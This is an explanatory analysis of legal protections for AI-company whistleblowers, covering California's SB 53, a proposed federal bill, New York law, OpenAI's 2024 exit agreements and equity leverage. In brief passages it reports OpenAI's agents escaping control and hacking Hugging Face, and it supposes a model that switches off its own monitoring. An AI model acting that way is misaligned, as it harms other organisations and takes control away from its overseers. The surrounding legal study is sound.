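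SB 53 also excludes risks from model answers that are available elsewhere in much the same form, such as in a textbook, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful federal activity can be very dangerous, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. An employee who fears that a lawful military use of her company's model will go wrong may therefore have no protection. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

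SB 53's thresholds specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. If the researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, a judge would have to decide whether that risk is "material". A risk of that size ought to count as material when thousands of lives are at stake.

An employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief about a risk. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for transparency, therefore overstated the problem when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the employee does have to judge whether a danger could injure 51 people or only 30, and if she is afraid of losing her job, she may stay silent rather than risk getting it wrong.

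The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law protects an employee only after someone has been hurt, unless she predicts a catastrophe or reports a violation. It seems to have confused two definitions. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that term determines which employees are covered. What they may report depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns harm that has not happened yet.

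### The Hugging Face incident

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

An employee's right to warn about a danger does not depend on whether her company has to report an incident. Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI had told her manager in June that the agents might escape and attack another company. She would have described an autonomous cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk.

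She would still have needed a reason to think that one incident could cause enough harm. A break-in at a website that hosts AI models probably would not cause that much, but the same agents might kill many people if they got into a hospital network or a power grid. She would be much safer explaining this in her warning than saying only that the agents might hack someone.

The hack has led to calls for a stronger law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom made a mistake in 2024 when he vetoed a broader bill, and in signing this one instead. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. The company wanted developers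 to monitor those models and improve their security. These changes would not have given its staff any new protection, and California does not appear to have amended the whistleblower sections in 2026.

### Whom an employee may tell

A covered employee may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or fix the problem. She may also use the state's whistleblower hotline.

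Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because SB 53 also requires the Attorney General to give the state legislature an annual summary of these reports. It is less clear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", so an employee who wants to write to one would be safer also writing to a federal agency.

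The wording about colleagues may not protect the researcher if she tells a company lawyer that a model could cause a catastrophe. The lawyer may have no responsibility for safety incidents, in which case he is not "another covered employee". Telling her own manager avoids this problem. If she is reporting a violation, section 1102.5 helps her, since it covers reports to any employee with authority to investigate.

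SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report concerns anonymously within the company. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, so xAI can be large because of SpaceX's revenue even if its own is small. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on what it has done. Every quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

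An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. To be protected from retaliation, she needs reasonable cause for that belief, which is harder to show. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel as the law intends and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished her. The law does not expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her.

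Anonymity can also make it harder to prove that the employer knew who made the report. If the researcher reports anonymously and her manager moves her off the project a week later, he can say he didn't know the report was hers. She may be better off signing the report, unless she is confident that nobody will guess who wrote it.

### Pressure to resign

SB 53 forbids retaliation but does not define it, and the prohibition is badly worded. It bars a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract that prevents" a covered employee from making a report "or retaliates against" her for making one. Read literally, this prohibits retaliation only by a rule, regulation, policy, or contract, so it would not cover a manager who takes an employee off a project for making a report.

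If a company argued that only a written policy could break the law, the argument should fail. The same section refers to a "prohibited action against the covered employee" and lets a company discipline or dismiss her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". Neither phrase would make much sense under the company's reading.

If the ban covers what managers do, California courts would probably apply the *Yanowitz* test, as they do under section 1102.5. Pressure that materially affected the researcher's work or prospects would then be unlawful even if she never resigned. If she did resign, a court would treat her resignation as a dismissal only if she satisfied the strict rule in *Turner*.

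She could argue for a more generous test, because SB 53 requires judges to consider the "chilling effect on other covered employees" when they decide whether to grant a temporary order. That requirement resembles the deterrence test in *Burlington Northern*, but it appears only in the rules on temporary orders, so a court may not apply it more widely. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so courts have had little time to consider these questions.

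The temporary orders may be the most useful part of the law for someone under pressure to quit. A covered employee can ask for one before the court decides her case, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the section. The order stays in force while the company appeals. The researcher lost her project on 10 March, so she could ask a court that month to restore it, instead of resigning in April and arguing for years about whether she was forced out.

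Many employees would hesitate to do this because it means suing a company while still working there. The order also would not stop her manager from being cold to her. But it would let her test her claim without first giving up her salary and unvested shares.

### Money and contracts

The law is much less clear about what money she could recover. Section 1107.1 lets a court order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees but does not mention lost wages or damages. Luskin expects this omission to cause further litigation. The Institute for Law & AI assumes an employee who sued would be entitled to damages.

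The gap matters most to employees who warn about a danger without reporting a violation, because they cannot use section 1102.5. They may be able to bring a California public-policy claim, however, because SB 53 now states a policy that could support one. A researcher whose company dismissed her for a protected warning, or forced her to resign over it, could therefore bring that claim as well and seek damages. SB 53 provides that its remedies add to those under other state laws.

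The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is unlikely to deter a large developer. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which is less than many AI researchers earn in two weeks. By comparison, the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework.

Section 1107.2 provides that a loss in the value of equity is not damage to property. This is meant to stop a fall in a company's share price from counting towards the $1 billion threshold. It should not prevent a court from compensating an employee for shares she lost through retaliation.

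SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports the law protects. The developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents her from reporting other violations under section 1102.5. SB 53 does not protect public statements, so a contract can still forbid her to criticise the company in public. The law therefore still allows many of the terms in exit agreements.

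### How the bill became narrower

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and Wiener introduced another bill.

SB 53 was at first mainly a whistleblower bill. The March 2025 version would have protected people who reported "critical risks", required anonymous reporting channels and set up a public computing cluster (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Wiener later added the rules on safety frameworks. A version with those rules still protected "employees and contractors", according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

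By 5 September the protections were much narrower. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the recent changes, several of which affected staff:

- contractors lost their protection
- some kinds of critical safety incident now required actual harm
- publicly available information and lawful federal activity no longer counted towards catastrophic risk
- the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies needed an anonymous channel

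The San Francisco Public Press found that the September amendments also limited protection to employees with responsibility for safety incidents. It could not establish who had asked for the change. Wiener said he did not remember the details, and his office would not name the people involved.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, explained the thinking to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people could use the protections, more people would use them unfairly. He also said the sponsors took seriously the companies' fears about losing trade secrets and about whistleblowers drawing them into public disputes.

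The worry about trade secrets is a weak reason to protect fewer people. SB 53 protects reports to managers, certain colleagues and the government, none of which makes a secret public, and it exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. Gandhi's point about unfair use is a better reason, because each additional protected person might sue over an ordinary transfer. A company with thousands of covered employees would face more of these disputes than one with fifty.

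Business groups thought even the narrower bill went too far. In a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to rewriting whistleblower law "for just one industry". They argued that existing laws already covered AI safety and used a clear standard, illegal conduct, whereas people could disagree about what counted as a "specific and substantial danger". That phrase is vague, but existing law left a larger gap than the letter suggested. The letter cited Sarbanes-Oxley as protecting people who report dangers to public health, when it protects people who report fraud.

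Some of the bill's early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition threatened transparency. The outlet also compared SB 53 unfavourably with federal laws for aviation, vehicles and railways, which it said protect employees and contractors who report any hazard. That slightly overstates the older laws' protection, since the aviation statute covers reports of violations, not every hazard. Still, neither Gandhi nor the business groups gave a good reason for leaving out contractors, whom companies often hire to look for the dangers SB 53 addresses.

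### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would protect many of the people SB 53 leaves out. Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still a proposal when Luskin compared it with SB 53 that October, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. It would protect them for reporting any of these:

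- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a violation of federal law in the development or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The last item would cover most serious warnings about a lawful launch. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so a danger to 49 people could qualify. As Luskin describes the bill, the whistleblower must act in good faith but does not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

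An employer might argue that when a researcher first reported a danger, the company had not yet failed to respond. If her first email says "This model could help someone make a nerve agent", her manager can reply that he was still looking into it. She would be safer if her email explained that the company already knew about the problem and was going ahead with the launch anyway.

The bill would also apply more clearly than SB 53 to pressure that stops short of dismissal. It would forbid employers from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a whistleblower. It does not mention constructive discharge, but a court might still interpret it to cover that, as one court did with the False Claims Act.

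A whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department did not make a final decision within 180 days. She could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. A contractor or former employee might have no job to return to, so the compensation could matter more to them.

No contract, including an employment or severance agreement, could waive these rights or require the employee to use arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements. Without an arbitration agreement, a jury and the public might hear what the company did, and some companies would probably pay a lot to avoid that.

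The bill would be especially valuable if California's law, SB 53, could no longer be enforced. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could make SB 53 unenforceable.

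### New York's different approach

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 included protection for employees and contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December.

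The San Francisco Public Press reported that New York will instead rely on its general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". This may well protect AI staff better, because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, the law extends to contractors and covers a risk of significant harm to even one person. A product engineer in a developer's New York office could therefore be better protected when warning of a catastrophe than a colleague with the same job in San Francisco.

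### Four workers at one company

Suppose four people have the same concern about a new model from a large AI developer in California. One evaluates risks for the company, one is a product engineer there, one is a contractor who tries to break the model's safeguards, and one left the company last month.

| | Warns of a catastrophe, California | Reports a breach of SB 53, California | Warns of a catastrophe, federal bill |
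|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Product engineer | Probably not protected | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Former employee | Protected if she spoke up before leaving, otherwise unclear | The same | Protected |

The risk evaluator has the strongest claim, but she should write her warning carefully. If she reports that the model explained how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the company may reply that the same instructions are in a library book. She should say what the model added, such as correcting a mistake that would have ruined a beginner's first attempt.

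The product engineer works on the chatbot's memory and, while fixing a bug, finds logs suggesting that the model has been switching off its own monitoring. His job does not make him responsible for that risk, however well he understands it. He could argue that he was "addressing" the risk once he started looking into the logs. A safer course is to check the company's published framework. If it promises constant monitoring, he can report that the company is not following it, and section 1102.5 should protect him even though he is not a covered employee.

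The contractor is worse off because section 1102.5 does not cover contractors either. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the amendments left outside testers and auditors without protection. The contractor's best argument may be that he is really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this argument could succeed for someone who has worked full-time for one company under a long contract. California law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that his work is outside its usual business. Testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business. The argument would be much harder to make for a tester who spends two weeks at each of ten companies.

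For the former employee, the timing of her report matters most. If she warned her manager in March and the company forced her out in April, she was an employee at both points, and leaving does not end her claim. If she first contacted the Attorney General after she left, the company could argue that she was no longer "an employee responsible for" anything. She could reply that the US Supreme Court has read "employees" in Title VII's ban on retaliation to include former employees, since an employer can still punish people after they leave. A California court might agree, but she would be taking a risk, particularly if the company still had some control over her shares.

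## Non-disclosure terms and equity at AI developers

A company can keep some control over a former employee's shares through documents she signed when she joined, received the shares, or left. Those documents may also limit what she can say about the company and where she can sue it. They usually contain four clauses with different effects, though people often call all of the documents "the NDA".

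| Clause | When she usually signs it | What it stops her from doing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | On joining | Sharing the company's secrets, both during the job and afterwards |
| Non-disparagement | On leaving, sometimes on joining | Criticising the company, even if she uses only public facts |
| Release of claims | On leaving | Suing over anything that happened before she signed |
| Arbitration | On joining | Taking a dispute to court instead of a private arbitrator |

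Suppose the researcher wants to publish an article about the launch she objected to. If she reveals that in an unpublished test the model gave useful advice on making explosives, she breaks her confidentiality clause. If she only calls the launch reckless, without revealing anything secret, she breaks her non-disparagement clause. A release of claims would stop her from suing over the loss of her project, but not from publishing either version. With an arbitration clause she could still bring that claim, but an arbitrator would decide it instead of a jury, usually without a public hearing.

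A new employee does not know what she may later want to say about the company, and she is unlikely to turn down the job over a clause in her contract. By the time she leaves, she knows what she wants to say but may need the money. An employer normally obtains a release of legal claims by offering severance pay that it does not otherwise owe. The release covers only past events, so she could still sue if the company punished her a month after she signed. An arbitration clause does not bind OSHA or other agencies, which can still investigate.

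OpenAI's old exit agreements were unusual because the company asked people to sign them in order to keep equity they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, joined OpenAI hoping it would invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable. He left in the spring of 2024 because he thought it had not. According to VentureBeat, he said that his exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, which he considered unethical. His refusal to sign it put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, an opinion piece calling for stronger legislation.

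On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this passage of her article on his blog.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in a statement reproduced by the blog Pixel Envy that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that OpenAI's earlier exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and was embarrassed.

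Piper then obtained company documents that made Altman's explanation harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary of her report, Altman and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed some of the documents that let OpenAI take back equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman may not have read everything he signed, but as chief executive he is still responsible for the clauses he signed.

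Some departing employees had only a week to decide whether to sign. That may have been legal, since California requires employers to allow at least five business days for most exit agreements, but it is little time to find a lawyer and work out what a stake in a private company is worth.

OpenAI changed course within days. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. VentureBeat describes Kokotajlo as having given up his equity. By OpenAI's account he never lost it, though he could not have known that when he refused to sign.

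No court ever ruled on the exit agreements, so an employee who leaves another company with similar terms cannot point to a precedent. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for OpenAI's reversal and think the law offered Kokotajlo little protection, which seems right.

In June, thirteen current and former AI employees published an open letter. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI and the other two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen were anonymous, according to Time. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they asked AI companies to accept four principles:

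- a company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- it will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation
- it will let them raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- it will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed

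A company could accept the ban on silencing criticism without revealing any secrets, because the ban concerns public information and personal opinions, as Saunders explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. The last principle would require much more of a company, because each employee would have to judge when the other methods had failed.

In July the Washington Post reported on a letter to the SEC from OpenAI whistleblowers, who had also filed a formal complaint with the agency. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. This allegation was legally more serious than the threat to equity, because companies generally cannot pay people not to talk to the SEC,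 even though they can often pay for a promise not to criticise them in public.

Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was worried the agreements were stifling reports to the government (Grassley, 2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

### Developers' current terms

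OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is now the most detailed public whistleblowing policy of any frontier developer. It covers employees and contractors, who may raise any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society. They do not have to identify a violation or predict a certain number of deaths. They may also go to regulators, Congress or the California Attorney General without telling the company.

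The policy's definition of retaliation includes reducing someone's responsibilities and deliberately isolating them. If the researcher worked at OpenAI, the policy would cover both her email saying that the model is dangerous and the loss of her project. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how most managers would describe a performance plan.

An employee might not be able to enforce OpenAI's policy in court. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that internal policies do not usually create legal rights, and that the at-will terms in most US employment contracts leave managers free to act as they like. Still, the policy could be useful evidence under a statute that does protect her, because it lists reduced responsibilities as an example of retaliation,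 which would make it awkward for the company to argue that losing a project is trivial.

OpenAI also treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. It investigates reports of fraud to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. When someone escalates a safety concern, OpenAI reviews whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and it states that this is not a formal investigation. Such a review is reasonable for a close call about a launch, but not very reassuring to a researcher who accepts that the right people decided and thinks their decision was terrible.

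Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which AIWI says covers breaches of the company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clauses existed. Anthropic has revised the rules since then, so a departing employee would need to check whether the current version keeps that promise.

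Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have a non-disparagement clause that lasts after they leave. Two researchers resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work, which prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Many had signed the clause as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

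Google says it does not plan to enforce the clause after people leave, and it has begun to drop the clause from new contracts. It has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". The clause may just come from an old template that nobody reviewed. Either way, a company that does not plan to enforce a clause can easily release people from it in writing, as OpenAI did, which gives former employees much more security than a statement to a newspaper.

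British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a legally protected disclosure. The DeepMind clause therefore matters most for criticism that the law does not protect, such as a blog post arguing that the company is moving too fast.

Very little is public about xAI's terms. In late 2025, xAI said in a Future of Life Institute survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private. AIWI found in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs. Job candidates at these companies have the most bargaining power before they accept an offer, so that is the best time to ask for the policy, the equity plan and the standard exit agreement.

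### How equity discourages complaints

Unvested shares are the simplest form of leverage, because an employee who leaves normally forfeits them. If the researcher received $2 million in shares that vest in equal quarterly installments over four years, and left after 18 months, she would keep $750,000 and lose $1.25 million. Such forfeiture is usually legal. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a broker had taken part of his pay in restricted shares and quit before they vested. The California Supreme Court held that he had not earned the shares, so Citigroup owed him nothing for them. Because he had left by choice, the ruling does not settle what a company owes an employee it forced out.

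Taking back vested shares is much more aggressive, and a company's equity plan, which few employees read closely, may allow it. Piper reported that the documents of OpenAI's holding company gave it very broad power to reclaim former employees' equity. A plan may instead let the company buy back vested shares at a price it sets, so a former employee can lose money without having any shares cancelled. If investors recently paid $500 a share and the company pays her $300, she loses 40% of the shares' value.

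A company can also let a former employee keep her shares but stop her from selling them. Shares in a private company don't trade on an open market, so employees often depend on tender offers, which are sales arranged by the company, to turn their shares into cash. A former employee excluded from these sales may hold shares worth over a million dollars and still be unable to pay her rent. According to CNBC, OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that it would let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones. Anthropic lost most of its power to block sales when it listed its shares, because its staff can sell them on the stock market after any initial waiting period.

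Options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price, often expire 90 days after she leaves. An employee with 20,000 vested options at $10 each, in a private company whose shares are worth $110, would need $200,000 within three months to buy the shares. She may then owe tax on a paper gain of $2 million, with no way to sell any shares to pay it. If she cannot raise the money, she loses the options. Some companies allow several years instead, which costs them little and makes it much easier for someone to leave on principle.

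An employee who has read her equity plan will know what she could lose by reporting a safety violation, even if no manager mentions it. Some of the pressure does not depend on any contract clause. If she owns $2 million in shares and her warning halves the share price, she loses $1 million, and no whistleblower law will compensate her for it. But an employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign and say what she thinks, which most whistleblowers in other industries cannot.

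### Limits on what a contract can forbid

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers' letter about OpenAI drew on the SEC's rules against such agreements.

A company can break this rule without punishing anyone. The SEC's first case, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering company that had told witnesses in internal investigations they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC did not know of anyone who had stayed silent as a result, but KBR still paid $130,000. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.

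These are tiny sums for a frontier developer, and they go to the government. An employee generally cannot sue under the rule. The rule also covers only securities violations, so it would help a researcher who tells the SEC that her company lied to investors about a test, but not one who tells a health agency that a model could help someone start an epidemic.

A researcher who reports a violation may need to hand over confidential test results to prove it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects her from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include them in a court filing made under seal. The Act also covers contractors. If an employer leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreement, it cannot recover punitive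 damages or legal fees from an employee it sues for taking trade secrets.

The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to get the results. It also requires a suspected violation, which leaves a gap for AI staff. California's SB 53 lets a covered employee warn the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk even if her company has broken no law, and it bans contracts that would prevent this. But if she does not suspect a violation, the federal immunity does not clearly apply to the secrets she discloses. A company might be reluctant to sue her for warning the state about a catastrophe, but she would be safer describing the danger without technical details or identifying a possible violation as well, such as a breach of the company's published safety framework.

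Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee cannot sign away her whistleblower rights as a condition of her job, and an employer cannot use an arbitration clause she signed before the dispute to keep a claim under the Act out of court. She can probably still settle a claim that has already arisen, since otherwise employers would have little reason to pay for a settlement. Two federal appeals courts have let employers send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration, because Congress did not include the same ban in Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision. A researcher at a public AI company could therefore have her Sarbanes-Oxley claim heard in court while an arbitrator decides her Dodd-Frank and California claims about the same job transfer.

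Labour law can go further by making it illegal even to offer certain terms. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a Michigan hospital offered severance pay to eleven employees it was laying off if they agreed not to criticise it or discuss the agreement. The National Labor Relations Board held that the offer itself was unlawful, because the terms would discourage employees from discussing working conditions and helping each other with complaints. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning. The Board often reverses its own decisions when the presidency changes hands, so an employee would need to check that this one still stands before relying on it.

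The decision does not protect supervisors, managers or independent contractors. A senior researcher who uses her own judgement to assign work to three colleagues may be a supervisor, whatever her job title. That could exclude some of the people who know most about a company's safety decisions. Protection also depends on the subject of the complaint. A former employee who complains that her team was working 90-hour weeks before a launch is discussing working conditions. A complaint that the model could help terrorists probably doesn't qualify unless she can connect it to those conditions.

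California law also generally bars employers from using a non-disparagement clause in an exit agreement to stop a former employee from discussing conduct at work that she reasonably believes was unlawful. That would help someone who saw a manager falsify a report to a regulator, but not someone who objects to a lawful launch.

### Secrets and the press

None of these laws gives a researcher a general right to disclose company secrets to a journalist. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct, alongside fraud and bribery. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling information. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

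The case against protecting a disclosure is stronger when an employee makes it to a newspaper than when they make it to an outside evaluator. A journalist's job is to publish, while an evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement with the company can investigate a concern without making it public.

Employees in the European Union have somewhat more freedom to speak publicly. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy acknowledges that the law may protect someone who goes public after the company or an authority has failed to act in time, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. An OpenAI employee in Dublin might therefore be able to speak to a newspaper when a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence could not.

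Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a description of the company's security could help someone steal the weights. Even a well-meant leak can be dangerous. For example, a researcher who wants to prove that a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent may be tempted to publish the instructions. Companies also store users' private conversations with their models, and those users never agreed to have their conversations used as a whistleblower's evidence.

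Several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed bills that would protect whistleblowers because of the risk to trade secrets, according to The Information. But federal law already lets employees in every industry disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence when they report a suspected violation.

Security does not justify a non-disparagement clause, because a confidentiality clause already covers the weights, test results and security arrangements. A non-disparagement clause adds only a ban on opinions and public facts. It can be fair in a settlement where both sides agree not to disparage each other and the employee receives something she was not already owed. It is much harder to defend as a standard term for safety researchers, whose honest opinion of their former employer is useful to the public.

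### When a contract term is retaliation

Imposing a bad contract term is retaliation only if the employer did it because the employee complained. The researcher signed her non-disparagement clause when she joined, before she had complained, so the company cannot have imposed it for that reason. The causal link is also missing if every departing employee receives the same exit agreement. The clause may be void, or may violate Rule 21F-17 or SB 53, but those claims are separate from retaliation.

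The insurer Allstate ended the jobs of about 6,200 sales agents and let them continue as independent contractors if they signed a release of claims. In *EEOC v. Allstate* (2015), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission argued that Allstate was retaliating against agents who refused to sign. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed and held that an employer may ask for a release in return for something the worker is not otherwise entitled to.

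That reasoning does not fit OpenAI's 2024 agreements, because employees were already entitled to their vested equity. A departing employee could have argued that OpenAI was threatening to take her property, not making her an offer. She would still have had trouble calling the threat retaliation, since OpenAI made the same threat to people who had never raised a safety concern. Contract law would probably have been a better basis for a claim.

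An employer can break the law by refusing a favour as punishment for a complaint, even if it was otherwise entitled to refuse. For example, a company might usually give departing researchers three years to exercise their options, but hold one to the 90 days in her contract after she reports the company to the Attorney General. It might insist that it was only enforcing the contract, but that is a poor defence if it waived the same deadline for ten other people that year. The same reasoning applies if it leaves her out of a tender offer, buys back only her shares, or writes a lifetime ban on criticism only into her exit agreement.

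By then the researcher may have left, so she also needs a law that protects former employees. Shell Oil fired Charles Robinson in 1991, and he filed a federal complaint alleging race discrimination. He alleged that when he later applied for a job elsewhere, Shell gave him a bad reference because of the complaint. In *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), a unanimous Supreme Court let him sue under Title VII's ban on retaliation. Justice Thomas reasoned that "employees" could include former employees, and that the ban would be much less useful if a company could escape it by firing someone first.

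Losing the right to sell $2 million in shares would deter a reasonable person from complaining at least as much as a bad reference would. But *Robinson* interpreted Title VII, and courts do not always read other statutes the same way. The Labor Department's regulations extend Sarbanes-Oxley's protections to former employees, while federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the False Claims Act covers them.

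Debbi Potts, who ran a college campus in Wyoming, resigned in 2012 and accepted $7,000 in return for promises that included not disparaging the college's owner. She later complained to the college's accreditor, and the owner sued her for breaking the agreement. Potts argued that the lawsuit was retaliation. In *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018), the Tenth Circuit rejected her claim, holding that the False Claims Act covers only retaliation that happens during employment. The Sixth Circuit took the opposite view in 2021, in the case of a doctor who said his former hospital had blacklisted him.

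The Sixth Circuit has the better argument. A company that is barred from punishing a whistleblower while she works there should not be free to punish her once she resigns. Protection after resignation matters more at an AI developer than at most employers, because the company may control a large part of a former employee's wealth for years after she leaves.

Even under a law that covers former employees, a former employee would need to show that the complaint that provoked the company was protected. She has a promising claim if she told the Attorney General about a violation and the company then excluded her from a tender offer. But she probably has no retaliation claim if the company sued her for giving a newspaper an unpublished test result, however important the result was.

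## Proving the reason for the employer's action

Suppose a law protected the researcher's complaint and taking away her project was an adverse action. She could still lose her case if her manager had another reason for moving her. Managers often have one, because an employee who complains may also be late with her work, rude to colleagues or careless with confidential files. A judge or jury may then have to decide what the manager would have done if the employee had never complained.

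The statute determines how sure they must be, and which side has to convince them.

### The tests of causation

Under the strictest of the common tests, an employer's action counts as retaliation only if the employer would not have taken it "but for" the complaint. The Supreme Court adopted this test for Title VII retaliation claims in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), by five votes to four, and OSHA applies it to section 11(c). The complaint need not be the only cause. If the researcher's manager moved her because she had complained and missed a deadline, and neither reason alone would have been enough, the complaint was a but-for cause.

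Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority in *Nassar*, worried that an employee who expected to lose his job could make a baseless complaint first and then sue. Justice Ginsburg replied that the ruling gave people who complain about discrimination less protection than the people who suffer it, because Title VII has an easier test for discrimination itself.

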